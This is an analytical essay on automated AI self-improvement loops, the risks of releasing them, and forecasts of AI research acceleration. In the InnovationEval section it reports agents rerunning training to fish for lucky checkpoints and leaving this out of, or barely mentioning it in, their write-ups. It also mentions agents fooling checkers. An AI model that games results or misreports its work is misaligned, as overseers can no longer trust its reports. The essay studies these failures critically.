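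The path of a search can vary even more than its final score. Srikanth and colleagues list several rejected AIDE² rewrites that fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, differences they consider noise. With slightly different luck, the loop would have accepted some of them and built on different code. An outsider should therefore compare the final agents on new tasks and not expect the same sequence of discoveries.

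Publishing hidden tests lets others check a score but spoils the tests for future use. The Athanor paper now names the six sources of its hidden suite, so outsiders could rebuild most of it and re-score the model if they had the weights. But Athanor lets its agents read research papers online, so the next team of agents could find the list. Each new campaign will need a new hidden suite, for example one built from contests held after the agents finish.

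An outside organisation can instead keep the questions secret and do the scoring, as NVIDIA did in its competition. NVIDIA ran every team's adapter on identical machines, and teams could not change the code that generated the answers or use the internet during the test. This confirms a score without exposing the questions or publishing the weights. A loop can still use the scores to guide its search, as A-Evolve-Training did with the public leaderboard, so the organiser also has to limit attempts or keep a final test back. The scorer also can't tell whether a person or an agent wrote the recipe.

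### The case against full release

The main argument against releasing a complete loop is that it will optimize whatever score its user supplies. Zhou and colleagues look forward to a time when anyone with GPUs, model access and an automatic score for some behaviour can have agents train a model to produce it. That would include someone whose score rewards writing malware or deceiving people. The researcher agent might refuse, and a company that provides it can watch for abuse. But a user who runs an open-weight model as the researcher avoids that supervision and can retrain the model to refuse less.

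Releasing weights carries a separate risk because developers can't recall them after a problem appears. Athanor's twelve tests cover six useful skills but don't measure refusals, even though other self-training experiments have made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Detailed logs of how agents fooled a checker help researchers build a better one, but they also give future agents tricks to try.

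These arguments seem weak for the systems built so far. Athanor's model has only 4 billion weights, and the vendor already offers a stronger one of the same size for download. Karpathy's loop, OpenEvolve and the main training tools that Athanor uses are also public, so withholding one more system would do little to stop a capable attacker. Release also has clear benefits, since it lets outsiders find and fix faults in an evaluator and test a model's refusals.

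The arguments against releasing everything are much stronger for a loop that can improve the most capable models. Even then, developers could allow most of the checks by giving the weights to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, letting auditors read the complete logs, and publishing the lineage with dangerous details removed. Logs are the best evidence for claims of autonomy, and releasing them would usually help an attacker less than releasing a working system. A company that publishes neither logs nor weights, and allows no outside audit, can't justify this by the risk of misuse alone.

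## What the loops show about the pace of automated AI research

Outsiders have rerun few of these loops, but forecasters still have to interpret the results. A typical forecast fits a trend to something measurable today and extends it to a level that stands for full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolate uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, to the point where a company would rather fire its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. For example, suppose uplift is 3 now, full automation corresponds to 33, and uplift minus one doubles every four months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 2 to 32, which takes four doublings, or 16 months.

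A straight extrapolation like this leaves out feedback. If AI does part of the research, each improvement may bring the next one sooner. Self-improvement loops test this effect on a small scale.

### A simple growth model

Let *A* be the efficiency of a developer's algorithms, so that when *A* doubles, the developer can train an equally capable model with half the computation. Each doubling has two effects. Better AI multiplies the research effort available each month by a factor *s*. But ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling needs *h* times as much effort as the last. The time for a doubling is the effort it needs divided by the effort available per month, so if the first takes *T*₁, the *n*th takes

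$$T_n = T_1\left(\frac{h}{s}\right)^{n-1}$$

Progress speeds up if *s* is greater than *h* and slows down if *s* is less than *h*. If the two are equal, every doubling takes the same time.

The table shows two invented cases. In both, the first doubling of *A* takes six months, and each doubling of *A* also doubles research effort (*s* = 2).

| Doubling | Months if *h* = 1.6 | Months if *h* = 2.5 |
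|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| 3rd | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| 4th | 3.1 | 11.7 |
| 5th | 2.5 | 14.6 |
| Total | 20.2 | 49.2 |

Each doubling of *A* doubles the research effort in the slow case too, so evidence that AI helps with research is not enough to show that progress will accelerate. In the fast case, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 30 months. That can't happen, so *h* must rise or *s* must fall before then.

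*s* probably also changes over time. While humans do most of the research, a better AI adds little to the total and *s* is close to 1. *s* rises as agents take over more of the work, so progress could slow for a while and then speed up.

The loops report scores, but the model is based on research effort, so they don't measure *s* directly. If an old research agent needs $10 to match what its successor achieves with $5, each dollar now buys twice as much effort. Srikanth and colleagues present AIDE² as a way to counter the diminishing returns of ordinary research spending, but the run's main result is a higher score at a fixed budget. Converting that result into a value of *s* requires knowing how much more the starting agent would have had to spend to match it.

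### When the supply of compute is fixed

Agents can think of ideas and write code quickly, but they need GPUs to test them. A standard way to model this, called a Cobb-Douglas function, combines research labour *L* and experiment compute *C* into total effort:

$$R = L^{1/2}\,C^{1/2}$$

The exponents give the two inputs equal weight. If *C* stays fixed and better AI doubles *L*, effort rises by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. The condition for acceleration changes from *s* > *h* to *s* > *h*².

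This reverses the fast case above. With *h* = 1.6, *s* would have to exceed 2.56, but it is only 2. The five doublings take 6.0, 6.8, 7.7, 8.7 and 9.8 months. To hold the pace steady, the developer would need 28% more compute for every doubling, or about 64% more each year.

The result depends on how well labour can replace compute. If labour can't replace compute at all, extra agents are useless once the GPUs are fully used, and each doubling takes 1.6 times as long as the last. But better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of *A* lets the same GPUs run twice as many equally useful experiments, effort doubles again and the fast case applies again.

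Human work can be a bottleneck too. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, argues that if non-coding work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If a share *f* of the work can't be sped up, output can increase by a factor of at most 1/*f*, so a team that spends half its time on such work can at most double its output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions.

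### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the odds of success (successes divided by failures) keep growing at the same rate, the share completed will reach about 71% in May 2027.

That extrapolation is fragile because researchers decide which tasks to hand over. If they give agents harder tasks as their trust grows, the percentage will understate progress. Success rates also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Projects that need both kinds of work therefore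 still need people.

Udinmwen also reports that the heaviest users spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. Agents run on the same kind of hardware as experiments, so a company with a fixed number of GPUs can't expand one without cutting the other. The growth model above leaves out this tradeoff.

METR made the most direct outside measurement at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

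According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They also can't check the 80% figure, which is a judgment.

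### The case for rapid acceleration

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) starts from METR's estimate. If progress is twice as fast and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. That puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers considered too fast when it came out.

The new forecast is for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

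Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a growth model to work out how much AI must already be helping. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. **From capabilities to algorithms.** Overall progress is the growth from better algorithms, *a*, plus the growth from more training compute, *c*. To double the total while *c* stays the same, algorithmic progress must run 2 + *c*/*a* times as fast. That is 3 times if the two were equal before, and 2.5 times if algorithms contributed twice as much. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up itself, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
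2. **From algorithms to labour.** If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. **Harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure must be higher, perhaps around 10.

If algorithms contributed most of the earlier progress, *c*/*a* would be small and the second step would give an answer closer to 4. But Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold uplift from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. If that uplift keeps growing with each new model, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

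Forecasters' recent record also supports this side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had modelled the question in detail, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that one unusually good model caused a single jump and progress then returned to its old pace.

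Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires the pace to have doubled, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

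The loops make the mechanism behind these numbers more believable. AIDE² improved a research agent for eight days without human edits, and Athanor's agents post-trained a useful model for about $11,800. But the evidence for compounding is weaker than the evidence for a speed-up. METR's main estimate compares one faster rate since October 2025 with one slower rate before it. In the growth model, a pace that jumps once and then holds steady means *s* and *h* are about equal. Compounding would require the rate to keep rising, and a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether it has.

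### The case for caution

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents can do a whole research project, including coming up with the idea. In the test, called InnovationEval, an agent must invent a post-training method as good as one from a recent human paper that it has never seen. That paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

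Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Each had to think of a method, write it, run the experiments and analyse the results. The score is the share of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing baseline that the agent's method achieved:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{baseline}}$$

Epoch also tested newer models whose training data probably included the paper, and ran Fable 5 again with access to the paper's text.

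| Agent | Access to SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score of any agent, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Below SDPO, after abandoning an attempt to implement it |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full text | Below SDPO |

A more generous reading gives Sol 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15% when Epoch compares scores after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to.

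Both agents also reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. If people have to check every result this carefully, agents add less research effort than their output suggests.

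The comparison is demanding, because SDPO is a published success and most research ideas fail. Human researchers who tried to invent a new method with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail. One paper is also a small sample, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The results in the last three rows of the table are harder to discount, because those agents didn't need a new idea and still couldn't get the full benefit of a known one.

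*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a similar limit using a different method, which it calls shadow evaluation. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The graders had spent months on their own answers, so they were well qualified to judge but may have been strict.

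The agents' engineering was good enough in shadow evaluations, while some agents in InnovationEval failed even though they had the right idea. Both results make sense if the missing skill is interpreting experiments. For example, Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after several negative experiments, although the method was sound and the agent's implementation was presumably at fault.

### Gains on scored tasks and the choice of questions

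A person chose the score that each loop in the earlier experiments was meant to improve. The two sides disagree about how much this matters. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the shadow evaluations, points out that most benchmarks of research ability are also limited to tasks with easily verified answers.

Recent tests suggest that the restriction hides a weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete, which had been doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

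People who expect rapid acceleration can reply that humans may keep choosing the questions while agents do everything else. But by Kwa's ceiling, if judgment takes 20% of a researcher's time and AI doesn't speed it up, total output can rise at most fivefold. Cotra's tenfold uplift is possible only if that share is 10% or less, or if AI already helps with judgment. Companies could find out which is true from records of how researchers spend their time. Epoch AI's list of over sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it, could give them a common set of categories.

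A larger InnovationEval would change forecasts more than any other measurement, if it used perhaps ten papers that the agents had never seen and included human teams working under the same limits. If agents matched the human teams, the main argument for caution would no longer hold. If they stayed near 15% while their coding scores kept rising, forecasters should give much less weight to coding trends.

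### Small models and large ones

Loops run experiments on small models because these take little compute, so their value to a leading laboratory depends on whether the results hold for larger models. The evidence so far is mixed. Karpathy's changes sped up a larger model, but AutoData's advantage in predicting text disappeared in a model ten times the size of the proxy model used in its experiments.

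The 3,000 GPU-hours in InnovationEval are still far less compute than the largest training runs use. If a modern GPU does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, those hours come to about 10²² operations at most. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be ten thousand times as large.

This disagreement also bears on how tightly compute limits progress. If tests on small models reliably predict results on large ones, a fixed supply of GPUs can support many useful experiments. If they don't, agents will have to wait for the few large runs that matter, and labour will be a poor substitute for compute.

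A laboratory could measure this by taking, say, 50 changes that a loop had accepted on a small model and retesting all of them, even those that looked unpromising, at several larger sizes. It could then calculate the average share of the gain that remains after each tenfold increase in compute, and check whether the best changes at one size are still the best at the next. If most of the gain remained up to 10²⁵ operations, forecasters could reasonably assume that compute is a weaker constraint. Laboratories probably have much of this data already but have strong commercial reasons not to publish it.

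### Whether returns flatten

Progress within a single campaign clearly slows down, and Athanor's last few points took far more resources to gain than its early ones. Across a whole company, METR found no strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The two findings can both be true. Athanor's agents did not themselves improve during the campaign. In the growth model, the work got harder while the supply of effort stayed the same, so *s* was 1 and progress had to slow. A company, by contrast, keeps adding better models, new data and more compute. A slowdown within a campaign is therefore only weak evidence against acceleration across generations of AI.

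Zhou and colleagues propose studying "autoresearch scaling", or how the best checkpoint and the understanding gained from a campaign improve as agents use more compute. One campaign gives one curve, but estimating *s* requires curves from successive generations of agents on the same task. PostTrainBench allows a simple version of this comparison. Scores under its ten-hour limit rose sharply between two Claude models released two months apart. However, these scores don't show how much more time the older model would have needed to catch up, and human researchers helped build the newer one. The ignition test compared two agents as improvers, but it had too few runs to determine whether one was better.

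A better experiment would run Athanor's task with three generations of agents, three times each, on new hidden tests. At the original campaign's price, the nine runs would cost about $106,000. The main result would be the cost of reaching a fixed score, such as 60 on the development suite. If each generation reached that score at half the previous generation's cost, each dollar would buy twice as much research effort as it did a generation earlier. The highest score each generation reached before levelling off would be just as informative, because agents that only reach the same maximum sooner save money without finding better solutions.
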